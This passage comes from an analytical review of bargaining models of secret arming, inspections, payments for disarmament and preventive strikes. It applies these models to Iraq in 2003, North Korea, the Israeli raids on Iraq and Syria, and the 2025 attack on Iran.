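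The model explains why a state that wanted to deter its opponent might hide the forces that could have done so. If China had revealed its army and deterrence had failed, American aircraft could have destroyed that army before it fought. Slantchev concedes that the account leaves out domestic politics in both countries and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. If it was, China had nothing left to gain from deterrence, and ordinary military secrecy would explain its behaviour just as well.

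Feints also make it harder to correct mistaken confidence. A rising state that has deliberately misled the declining state knows where that state's confidence came from, so it has no reason to read a firm stand as a sign of hidden strength. Slantchev argues that democracies may be at a disadvantage here, because public debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide whether they are prepared to fight.

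Slantchev's model does not include a rival whose power is growing, which also has to avoid a preventive attack while its new weapons are on order. Such a rival would rather look weak until the weapons arrive and strong afterward, so the declining side learns little about its present strength from its past modesty.

### Paying a rival to disarm

In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) ask when a government can use a weapons programme to extract a payment for giving it up. In their model, R is either motivated, meaning it values nuclear weapons for their own sake and would be dangerous with them, or normal, meaning it would give them up for nothing and poses no threat. D cannot see R's type or whether R has armed. D can attack, do nothing, or offer a payment for verified disarmament.

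R cannot extract a payment if it is certain to arm. If R expected D to pay, it could collect the same sum without the cost of arming. But if D knew that R was unarmed, it would offer nothing. D therefore pays only when it is unsure whether R has armed and R is unsure whether D will pay or attack. R has a reason to arm because D might attack, and in this model weapons help R in a war.

In Benson and Wen's numerical example, R is equally likely to be motivated or normal. D loses 0.3 by attacking if R is armed and 0.1 if it is not. Suppose also that a motivated R values its weapons at 0.2, that these weapons would harm D by 0.6, and that arming costs R a fifth of what the weapons would be worth to it in a war. D then pays R 0.2 in 80 per cent of cases and attacks in the other 20 per cent. R arms half the time overall, for instance if a motivated R arms with probability 0.8 and a normal R with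 probability 0.2. In that case, D loses 0.2 on average by attacking, the same as by paying, and would lose 0.24 by ignoring R.

D's generous offer is again high enough to satisfy the most demanding rival, so it is wasted on many of the others. Only 40 per cent of D's payments go to a motivated R that has armed, while 50 per cent go to an R with no weapons and 10 per cent to a normal R that would have disarmed without payment. Half of D's attacks also hit an unarmed R.

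D makes these payments only if a motivated R wants the weapons neither too little nor too much. In the example, if a motivated R valued them at more than 0.3, D would rather attack than buy R off, even if it knew R was armed. The payment must also be smaller than the harm D expects from an armed, motivated R, multiplied by the probability that R is motivated. Otherwise D offers nothing, however ambiguous R's programme is.

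Benson and Wen use these conditions to explain why the United States made offers to North Korea in the 1990s but apparently none to India. In their account, India wanted the bomb so much that no offer Washington was willing to make would have changed its mind, and Washington worried less about an Indian bomb than a North Korean one. The expected losses from attacking North Korea were also very high. American officials estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties and cost $61 billion. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, Washington instead promised two light-water reactors, oil and better diplomatic relations in exchange for inspections and a freeze on the weapons programme.

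The comparison is plausible, but Benson and Wen have no separate measure of how much each country wanted the weapons and infer it partly from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Their game also ends when R accepts the payment, so disarmament is permanent by assumption. But the Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. If R can take the payment and resume work later, the payment is worth less to D than it is in the model, and D may have to make it more than once.

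## Inspections, disclosure and deliberate ambiguity

A payment for disarmament makes sense only if R can show that it has disarmed. An R that never armed seems to have an easier task, because it could easily end the suspicion by opening its factories to inspectors. Economists' "unravelling" argument explains why it should. If proof is easy to provide and every state that never armed wants D to have it, they will all provide it, and D can infer that a state that refuses has armed.

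Governments with little to hide still refuse, as Iraq did before the 2003 invasion. The argument fails if D would attack a rival it knew to be unarmed, if inspectors would see more than the weapons they were looking for, or if a government would lose more by opening up than from an attack.

### Doubt as a deterrent

In the models of hidden arming discussed so far, R would be safe if it could prove that it had not armed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, instead consider a D that may want to attack for reasons of its own and holds back mainly for fear of R's weapons. D does not know whether R has invested in weapons, whether the investment succeeded, or whether R is a normal state or a "crazy" one that might share its weapons with terrorists. R does not know how much D would gain from an attack. Inspectors can establish whether R has weapons, but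 not whether it is crazy.

Suppose D's gain from attacking an unarmed R is equally likely to be any value between −0.5 and 0.5. Attacking an armed R lowers D's payoff by a further 0.5. If D leaves an armed R alone, D loses 0.1 when R is normal and 0.6 when R is crazy, and one R in ten is crazy. These values produce three types of D, defined by what D does when it knows whether R is armed. A dove (50 per cent) never attacks, an opportunist (35 per cent) attacks only an unarmed R, and a hawk (15 per cent) attacks even an armed R. A weapons programme lowers R's payoff by 0.256 and succeeds four times in five. If D attacks, R loses 1 if it is unarmed and 0.2 if it is armed.

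In one equilibrium, R always reveals whether it has weapons. Opportunists would attack any R they knew to be unarmed, so R always invests. R ends up armed 80 per cent of the time, and D attacks 22 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, R never admits inspectors. A crazy R still always invests, but a normal R invests only 37.5 per cent of the time. R ends up armed 35 per cent of the time, and D attacks 40 per cent of the time.

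Whether or not it is armed, R has no reason to disclose its status. If it proved it was unarmed, every opportunist would attack, and the risk of attack would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. If it displayed its weapons, D would take it for a crazy state, and the risk would rise to 60 per cent. This second result rests on an assumption about how D interprets an unexpected move. Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption by arguing that a crazy R gains more from keeping its weapons, and so has more reason to display them.

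In this example, every kind of D is better off with silence, even though attacks are more frequent, because R arms much less often. By doing without inspections, D in effect commits itself to leaving some unarmed rivals alone. A normal R is slightly worse off, because when it is armed, some opportunists now attack it who would not if they knew it was armed.

Whether inspections help depends largely on the cost of arming. If the programme cost more than about 0.30, a normal R would not arm even if D could see its weapons, and D would lose nothing by insisting on inspections. Below 0.22, R arms so readily that some opportunists would rather know what it has. Baliga and Sjöström show that whether D demands inspections may then reveal something about D. At a cost of 0.192, for example, there is an equilibrium in which opportunists in the middle of the range demand inspections, although the demand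 makes R certain to invest. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, since neither would act on an inspector's report and both want R unarmed. This equilibrium disappears if hawks are too common compared with doves, because the conciliatory message then no longer reassures R.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

D wants to know only whether R is arming, but an inspection may also reveal where R's ordinary forces are weak. R may fear inspections for this reason. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) explains Iraq's conduct this way, following Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors searching for banned weapons would have recorded how many other arms Iraq had and where it kept them, and Iraq's enemies could have used that information.

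The running example of hidden arming gives a rough idea of when an innocent R would agree to inspections. In that example, detection good enough to keep R from arming raises the two sides' combined payoff by 0.10. If exposure to a hostile neighbour lowers R's payoff by 0.06, D can compensate R and still gain. If it lowers R's payoff by 0.12, D will not offer enough for R to accept inspections, and secret arming and occasional attacks continue. Inspections are therefore most useful when they can show whether R is building the weapon without revealing much else, and seals on a reactor reveal less than a tour of air bases.

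Compensation is harder when the information is useful to D itself. Knowing where R's forces are raises D's chance of winning a war, and D cannot commit to forgetting their location. R then faces the commitment problem that a declining side usually faces, because agreeing to the inspection shifts power toward D.

According to the FBI's account, Saddam Hussein gave a version of this explanation after his capture, saying he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to admit inspectors. The statement fits both deterrence by doubt and the fear of exposure. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, however, the state that wants inspections, D, is also the one deterred by doubt. Iraq was trying to keep Iran in doubt, and the same doubt helped persuade the United States to invade.

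Why Saddam risked an American war remains puzzling, since the Gulf War of 1991 had shown that he would lose one. Schram finds a reason in Operation Desert Fox, the four-day bombing campaign the United States carried out in 1998 after Iraq turned inspectors away. If Saddam expected nothing worse than another such campaign, refusal would have looked tolerable. He told the FBI that Iraq "could have absorbed another United States strike".

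In Schram's model, R openly chooses how much to invest in future power. D can accept this, go to war, or use limited force, such as air strikes, sabotage or cyberattacks, to undo part of the gain. Only D knows exactly how good it is at such operations. In one of Schram's numerical examples, D is good at them with probability 0.8 and poor at them otherwise. At first R keeps its investment low enough that neither kind of D goes to war. D's publicly known capabilities then improve, which mostly helps the good D. R now invests about a third more, because the good D will tolerate it, and accepts a 20 per cent risk that D is the poor kind and goes to war. R and the good D both end up worse off than before, and the poor D gains nothing.

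To apply this to Iraq, Schram treats the refusal of inspectors as an investment in power because it protected military secrets. Saddam's own account could be self-serving, but in recorded conversations before the war he and his advisers also expected the Americans to rely on air strikes. In the model, an improvement in D's capacity for limited strikes cannot cause the harm Schram describes if it also raises D's prospects in a full war.

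### Governments for which opening up costs too much

In Jelnov and colleagues' model, D does not know whether R is building a bomb or how much R would suffer by admitting inspectors. R might lose so much face at home or with its allies that it would rather endure an attack than open its facilities, or it might prefer opening them to being attacked. Unlike Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist, this D wants to attack a rival that has the bomb and leave an unarmed one alone.

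Because some innocent governments always refuse, a refusal no longer proves that R is building a bomb. The following numbers are consistent with the preferences that Jelnov and colleagues assume. R values building a bomb without being attacked at 1, not building and not being attacked at 0.55, not building but being attacked at 0.05, and building and being attacked at 0. D attacks when it is more than 40 per cent sure that R is building, and its intelligence service is right 60 per cent of the time.

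In equilibrium, half of the governments that refuse inspection are building a bomb. D attacks after every alarm and after half of the reassuring reports. Of 100 governments that refuse, 50 are innocent. The service correctly clears 30 of those, but D attacks 15 of the 30. A government that values opening up at more than 0.2 admits inspectors and avoids the risk of attack.

If the service is right 90 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of the refusers build. D never attacks after a reassuring report, and it attacks after only 53 per cent of alarms, because most alarms are now false. Jelnov and colleagues likewise report that D becomes more hesitant to attack as its intelligence becomes more accurate, even after an alarm. Refusal also becomes safer, so a government opens up only if it values doing so at more than 0.52. Inspections therefore do most for peace when intelligence is poor and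 many governments can accept inspectors.

How much a state loses by accepting inspections depends on what would happen if it refused. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Iran's net loss from accepting them was fairly small, because refusing would have meant continued sanctions and possible unrest. They interpret Syria's surrender of its chemical weapons the same way, since its government expected worse if it refused.

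### The case for inspections

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, try to explain why 190 states had accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though these models suggest ambiguity is useful enough that many governments would presumably choose it. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside the treaty at the time. Benson and Wen compare their earlier model of payments for disarmament, in which D cannot see whether R has armed, with a version in which it can. In both, D does not know whether R is normal or motivated, and so dangerous with weapons.

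In the earlier example, D paid R to disarm 80 per cent of the time and attacked 20 per cent of the time. With inspections, D always pays. But every R now arms, instead of half, because even a normal R builds weapons so that D will pay it to disarm. D loses 0.2 on average with or without inspections.

The gain from inspections is much greater when the danger is worst. Suppose that a motivated R values weapons at 0.4 instead of 0.2, and that they would harm D by 0.8 instead of 0.6. Without inspections, both kinds of R arm and D always attacks. Inspections stop both kinds from arming, so D loses nothing, provided that the weapons would be worth less to R in a war than the cost of building them plus the loss from being attacked. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, D's credible threat to attack deters R once D can observe arming.

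Benson and Wen find only one set of conditions in which doubt deters attack, and the mechanism differs from Baliga and Sjöström's. D hesitates when it cannot see who has armed, because it might attack a harmless normal state. If D can see that R has armed, it thinks R is more likely to be motivated and becomes more willing to attack. A normal R may then arm in self-defence. In this model, ambiguity is better than inspections only if D is moderately worried about R's weapons and R values them in war as well as in peace. Benson and Wen think India before its 1998 tests may have met these conditions.

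They divide the possible values into six regions and find that ambiguity makes war less likely in only one of them, while inspections do so in as many as three. The argument for ambiguity therefore holds only under special conditions, but the number of regions doesn't show how many real rivalries fall into each. Inspections are also a fixed feature of their second model, so R never has to decide whether to admit inspectors. Their comparison of payoffs suggests that a motivated R would often object to inspections, because secrecy makes it harder to distinguish from a normal R.

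Payments may help bring the others in. In this model, D is more willing to pay when it can verify what it is buying, so inspections make payments more likely. Benson and Wen point to the civilian nuclear assistance that treaty members receive, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation department provided $114 million in 2010.

Inspections may also work without revealing anything. In a guest post on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*, William Spaniel argued that they make a weapons programme more expensive. Inspectors first visit the sites where a bomb would be cheapest to build, so a state that still wants one has to build it somewhere more expensive. R will then accept a smaller concession in return for not building, and its promise not to build becomes believable.

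The formula for the price of keeping R unarmed shows how much difference this can make. With a detection rate of 0.25 and an attack that disarms R for ten periods, R wanted 1.9 per cent of the stake and D would pay no more than 1.3, so there was no bargain. If inspections roughly double the cost of arming, from 0.05 to 0.104, R's price falls to 1.3 per cent and the bargain becomes possible, even though detection is no better. R can gain too, since it then receives regular payments instead of a rivalry in which it gained nothing. In a reply published with the post, Debs and Monteiro still stressed the information that inspections provide, but agreed that the effect of inspections on costs deserved study.

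### Better evidence and the risk of war

Better evidence for D does not always make war less likely. In an earlier example, where war destroyed a great deal, a fairly reliable report on R's strength raised the risk of war from zero to 5 per cent. A chapter of *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard's (2016) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, examines the problem more fully. The chapter, written with Thomas Jensen, follows a single crisis as D's information improves from useless to perfect.

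Suppose D is unsure what war would cost R. This is uncertainty about resolve rather than power, but the same reasoning applies. Each side is equally likely to win, and war would cost D 0.1. R's cost is 0.1, 0.15 or 0.3, each equally likely, so R will let D have at most 0.60, 0.65 or 0.80 of the stake. D receives a report that gives one of the three costs. If the report is wrong, it is equally likely to give either of the two incorrect costs.

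| Chance that the report is right | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| 33% (no better than a guess) | 0% |
| 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 15% |
| 65% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

With a useless report, D demands 0.60, which every R accepts. If the report is right 55 per cent of the time and gives R's cost as 0.3, D demands 0.80 instead. That demand is worth 0.62 to D on average, even though R will fight 45 per cent of the time. D knows exactly how often the report is wrong, so it is not taking this risk out of overconfidence.

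This example starts with no risk of war, so the risk could only rise. Balsgaard and Jensen prove that an increase is also possible when the risk starts as high as the model allows. If R's three possible costs are 0.02, 0.025 and 0.4, for example, the risk starts at 67 per cent and falls to 2.7 per cent as the report's accuracy rises to 92 per cent. It then jumps to 4 per cent, because D starts to trust reports that R's cost is 0.025 and raises its demand. This increase is small compared with the earlier fall, so better intelligence may still do far more good than harm in a crisis that is already dangerous.

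An earlier study by William Reed found that more precise information always lowers the risk. Balsgaard and Jensen say their result differs because Reed varied D's uncertainty while holding its average estimate fixed, which suits a comparison between different crises. Within one crisis, new evidence usually moves the average as well, and this shift tempts D to demand more.

R may also not know its own strength until it spends resources to find out, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a case where R can do this before D makes an offer, and D sees neither whether R has investigated nor what it found. By choosing to learn, R can thus turn shared uncertainty about its strength into private information.

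Suppose that R's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and that war costs each side 0.15. If R knows only this, it expects 0.35 from war, so D would like to offer exactly 0.35. But that offer leaves R indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when R gains the most from learning its true strength, in this case 0.05. If D believes that R has learned its strength, it does better to offer 0.45.

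When learning costs no more than 0.0125, R always learns, D offers 0.45, and war follows in the 25 per cent of cases where R turns out to be worth more than the offer. When learning costs more than 0.05, R never learns, and there is no war. The risk of war is highest, at about 40 per cent, when the cost is just below 0.05, because D's offer has fallen almost to 0.35 and R still learns 80 per cent of the time. A ban on weapons tests that made secret trials somewhat more expensive could therefore raise the risk of war, while a stricter ban could remove it.

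Learning can also prevent wars. When uncertainty is large compared with the cost of war, D makes a lower offer to an R that it believes to be informed. An R that has learned it is weak accepts this offer, which an uninformed R would reject. Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that a correlation between private information and war is poor evidence about whether private information causes war, because states decide how much information to acquire.

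### Promises of restraint

Inspectors can report on factories and arsenals, but not on how a government will use the power it gains. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), R is the United States, whose rivals may fear that advanced AI will let it threaten their survival. Patell and Guest ask how R could persuade these rivals that it would not threaten them in this way, so that they have no reason to attack first.

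A promise does not help prevent an attack if R gives up nothing by making it. In the running example, D attacks if it is more than one-third sure that R will use new power against it. Suppose D is certain that R will gain the power, and 40 per cent sure that R is aggressive. A restrained R will promise to behave, but so will an aggressive R, to delay an attack until it has the power. So D's estimate stays at 40 per cent, and it attacks.

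Spending money on a gesture in advance may not help either. Such signals normally work because only a sincere sender will pay for them. Here, an aggressive R gains 0.30 if D leaves it alone, so it would pay almost that much to seem harmless. A restrained R expects to gain less from its new power and might not be willing to pay as much.

A penalty that R incurs only if it breaks its word is more promising. A restrained R never incurs it, and if the penalty exceeds 0.30, even an aggressive R keeps the promise. A penalty of 0.10 would have no effect. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is large enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Foreign governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power may have little reason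 to fear that.

The penalty must also apply to whoever governs later. Suppose D is certain that R's present leaders are restrained, but sees a 35 per cent chance that their successors will be aggressive or that power will change the leaders themselves. That chance is still enough for D to attack. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared action difficult or impossible whatever R's leaders wanted. They regard some of the most effective mechanisms as particularly speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

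R can demonstrate restraint more easily when D is uncertain about more than R's intentions. If D thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the feared power is possible at all, a 70 per cent chance that R will get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that R would then abuse it, the combined risk is 29 per cent. At that risk D only just holds back, and a modest signal that lowers any of the three estimates widens the margin. If tests later prove that the power is possible, the risk rises to 42 per cent, and R has to offer a far stronger guarantee. D would want to check that guarantee itself, which could mean inspecting the systems that R most wants to keep secret.

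## What historical cases and experiments show

Debs and Monteiro claim that most sharp shifts in power come from arming. To support this, they count yearly changes in the balance between major powers from 1816 to 2007. They find 111 changes of more than 10 per cent in military indicators, but only 5 in economic and demographic ones.

The count shows that military strength can jump within a year, while population and industry rarely do, but the 111 shifts may not have been large enough to cause a war. Such data usually measure military strength by spending and troop numbers, which can rise faster than a side's chance of winning. Suppose two rivals spend the same amount and each side's chance of victory equals its share of their combined spending. If one then spends 10 per cent more, its chance rises only from 50 to 52.4 per cent. To gain the 11 percentage points that Powell's model requires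 when war destroys a tenth of the stake, it would have to spend 57 per cent more while its rival's spending stayed the same.

Some of the jumps were probably effects of war, since armies grow fastest once fighting has begun and shrink fastest after it ends. A yearly count also leaves out slow, sustained growth, such as that of a state that gains one percentage point a year for 15 years. A first nuclear weapon may not appear either, because it adds few troops and need not add much to a large military budget. The count is good evidence that arms change faster than economies do, but finding out whether a rival's hidden arms lead to war requires studying individual cases.

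### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro presented their theory on the blog *Duck of Minerva* as an explanation of the Iraq War, so the American-led invasion of March 2003 is its most important test.

American leaders had reason to doubt that a lack of evidence meant Iraq had no weapons programme. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped bombing during the 1991 Gulf War partly because Washington did not know that they existed or where they were. Inspectors then uncovered a far larger weapons programme than Western agencies had suspected. Fuhrmann finds that only one target of Operation Desert Fox in December 1998, a plant that housed machine tools, seems to have had any bearing on the nuclear programme. That could have meant that Iraq had little left to bomb, or that the Americans did not know where to look. Inspectors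 could not search for weapons in Iraq for almost four years after the operation.

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts disagreed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, an important piece of evidence, were probably not meant for enriching uranium. Inspectors returned in November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

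An example with invented numbers shows how a government could receive ElBaradei's report and still attack. Suppose American leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would be ten times as bad for them as a war. They would attack if they were more than 10 per cent sure that Iraq was arming. If they were 70 per cent sure before the inspections, a clean report would lower their estimate below 10 per cent only if inspectors could find an active programme about 95 times in 100. Three months of searching might well be less reliable than that, given that Iraq's government had already hidden one programme.

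Iraq fits the original model less well in another respect. American intelligence agencies reported a weapons programme that did not exist, so the invasion is closer to the variant with false alarms.

The 70 per cent in the example also needs explaining. Leaders who were only 25 per cent sure at first would have held back after a clean report if inspectors could find a programme just over two-thirds of the time. The same evidence and stakes can therefore lead to war or peace, depending on what a government believed beforehand. David Lake, a political scientist who replied to Debs and Monteiro on the same blog, had raised a related objection in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). Lake found both a commitment problem and private information in the run-up to the war, but argued that they did not explain enough. He argued that leaders in both countries misled themselves about the other,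 and that the Americans gave too little weight to the cost of governing Iraq after winning. Lake concluded that the study of war needs a theory of how people make decisions, including their biases.

This objection is strongest if the threshold for attack was fairly high. If American leaders were willing to attack at a 1 per cent chance of an Iraqi bomb, an unbiased estimate would probably have led them to the same decision. If they needed to be 30 or 40 per cent sure, bias may have changed their decision.

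Coe puts less weight on doubt about the weapons and more on the cost of peace. He had worked in the American defence community and thought that academic explanations did not match what policy advisers in Washington were saying before the war. He argues that peace can be so expensive that both sides expect to be worse off under it than after a war. Containing Iraq required continuing patrols, bases and sanctions. Suppose that containment destroys 1 unit of value a year for the two sides together. With a discount factor of 0.95, endless containment destroys 20 units in total. If a war would destroy 12 and settle the dispute, the two sides together lose less by fighting, and Coe accepts the implication that some wars leave them better off overall. But this conclusion depends on leaders' forecast of the war, and if the war destroys 30, containment would have been the better choice.

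If doubt about a current Iraqi weapons programme caused the war, as the theory of hidden arming suggests, proof that Iraq had none would have prevented it. On Coe's account, the war came from the cost of containment, and such proof would not have been enough because Iraq could have started again once the sanctions ended. The Iraq Survey Group's conclusion that Saddam Hussein wanted to revive his weapons programmes after sanctions supports Coe. But the American government built its public case mainly on weapons and programmes it said Iraq already had, and it would have struggled to make that case if there had been proof that they did not exist.

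The timing of the Iraq War does not show which explanation is right. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of what Iraq might do with new weapons and less patient with containment, and the quick defeat of the Taliban made another war look easy. The explanations also overlap, since containment was expensive partly because nobody could be sure what Iraq would do without it.

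### Why North Korea escaped attack

In the winter before the invasion of Iraq, North Korea expelled inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted a reactor that could produce plutonium. The United States attacked Iraq even though it had far better evidence that North Korea was arming.

In the models, the cost of attack explains this, since even certainty that R is arming does not justify an attack if C is larger than E. A 1994 American estimate put the toll of a Korean war at more than half a million military casualties and $61 billion. Before the invasion of Iraq, the White House budget director suggested that the war might cost $50–60 billion, so the expected loss of life accounts for most of the difference. By 2003 American agencies also thought that North Korea might already have one or two bombs, in which case an attack would have prevented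 less and risked more.

The United States eventually spent more than ten times the forecast amount on the Iraq war, and about 4,500 of its soldiers died. In the example above, leaders would attack at a suspicion of 10 per cent because they valued the danger at ten times the cost of war. If they had foreseen a cost ten times as high, they would not have attacked even if they had been certain that Iraq was arming. The error about the cost of war may therefore have mattered as much as the error about the weapons. The hidden-arming model cannot capture the error about cost, because both sides know C.

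The comparison with North Korea shows that governments do not simply attack the programme they have the best evidence about. It helps little in choosing between the explanations of the Iraq War, because Coe and Lake would also expect an enemy to be safer from attack if fighting it would bring heavy losses.

North Korea had come closer to being attacked a decade earlier. The crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. Fuhrmann reports that South Korea had seriously considered raiding the Yongbyon facilities as early as 1991. Inspections had worked as intended, but their findings led to a crisis, which ended without war in the Agreed Framework of 1994.

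### The Soviet bomb and two Israeli raids

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Earlier that summer, the CIA had judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date. This is a clear case of hidden progress, because the United States knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but underestimated how far it had got.

The Soviet atomic bomb is a weaker test of how hidden progress affects the risk of war. Coe reads it as a surprise success, but that requires Washington to have been willing to attack if it had known the truth, and there is little sign that it was. American forces had demobilised after 1945, the stock of atomic bombs was small, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in reply. Fuhrmann notes that some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but no president ordered one. If C was larger than E throughout,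 a correct estimate would have changed American preparations without causing a war.

Israel attacked nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann points out that each country's nuclear programme depended on a single facility and that neither country was about to build a weapon. Both raids therefore count against a simple reading of Bas and Coe's model, in which the threatened state waits until its rival's programme reaches the second stage before it attacks.

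One likely reason Israel attacked so early is that it was about to lose the chance. The Iraqi reactor, Osiraq, had not yet received its fuel, and the Israeli government argued that bombing it once it was fueled could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. In the model, waiting is dangerous only because R may finish the weapon. If D could also lose the chance to attack by waiting, it has a reason to attack sooner, even if the weapon is years away.

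In the Iraqi case, the rival's intention was hidden. France had supplied the Osiraq reactor for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA monitored it. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin nevertheless declared that Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs". The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in a secret programme that inspectors uncovered after 1991. The attack delayed one route to a bomb but made the next one harder to detect. In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, by contrast, an attack does not change how well D detects later arming. If detection becomes worse, D's later choices become more dangerous, as the American difficulty in judging Iraq in 2003 suggests.

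The United States and Israel reached different decisions about Syria from similar evidence. American analysts were confident that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because he believed an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". Israel then carried out the bombing itself. It had more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did, so a smaller chance that Syria would get one was enough for Israel to justify an attack.

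Coe set out to explain the "drawn-out, roller-coaster character" of American dealings with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Of Coe's examples, Iraq in the 1990s fits the model best. But the model allows a rivalry to take four courses, each illustrated by one or two cases, and since the course depends on luck, almost any outcome fits one of them. A stronger test would compare, year by year, what governments believed about a programme's progress with whether they attacked.

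### Attacks that governments considered and called off

A study of wars alone leaves out cases where a government considered an attack and decided against it. Fuhrmann's survey covers both. It finds that attackers had targeted the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons on more than a dozen occasions since 1941, beginning with a failed British commando raid on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. The table lists some of the attacks that governments considered but did not carry out.

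| Period | Government considering an attack | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Washington thought the military cost too high; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Egypt made plans but did not carry them out |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Indira Gandhi approved an attack, but India called it off |
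| 1994 | United States | North Korea | The Agreed Framework ended the crisis for some years |

In most of these cases the potential attacker knew about the programme but held back because it feared the consequences of an attack or because success would be difficult. The Kennedy administration discussed using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs against China. Officials in New Delhi feared foreign condemnation. The survey cannot include programmes that nobody noticed or plans that remain secret, so it is weak evidence of how often hidden programmes escape attack.

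Many attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iranian aircraft damaged Osiraq in 1980, days after Iraq had invaded Iran, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times. A country already at war risks little more by bombing its enemy's reactor. Such raids show that governments fear nuclear programmes, but not that this fear is enough to start a war. Fuhrmann acknowledges that only a handful of attacks happened outside existing wars.

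Fuhrmann finds that attacks are considerably more likely when the two states have fought before and when the target is authoritarian. In every strike on a state without nuclear weapons, the target was undemocratic, although several democracies considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann's explanation is that other states expect an authoritarian government to be less restrained in using the bomb. Another possible explanation is that authoritarian governments are harder to observe, so they can arm in secret, and poor detection makes attacks more likely even when a finished weapon would be equally dangerous. President Bush objected to an Iranian bomb partly because Iran's government was "non-transparent", which could support either explanation. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need authoritarian states that outsiders could watch closely, and these are rare.

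### Iran since 2025

Fuhrmann thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely to succeed than the raids on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had many facilities. He wrote this before Israel and the United States attacked the programme in June 2025.

Before the attack, outsiders could measure Iran's uranium much better than its intentions. Tollast (2025) reported in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* that the American agencies' annual assessment in March judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. UN assessments showed that Iran was rapidly producing more highly enriched uranium. The IAEA puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That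 is a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90 per cent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

Whether this attack was mistaken therefore depends on whether the attackers feared that Iran had decided to build a bomb or that it could build one quickly once it decided. American intelligence suggested that Iran had not made that decision, but its stockpile gave grounds for the second fear. In Bas and Coe's terms, a large stockpile raises the chance that R finishes before D can react, so D may attack without evidence that R has begun the last step.

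On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended inspections at the bombed sites.

American officials have given differing accounts of what followed. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment appeared to undercut President Trump's claims about the programme (Defense One, 2026). In March 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a Senate committee in written testimony that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme. She also wrote that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid, 2026), but she left that passage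 out when speaking. She said instead that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026).

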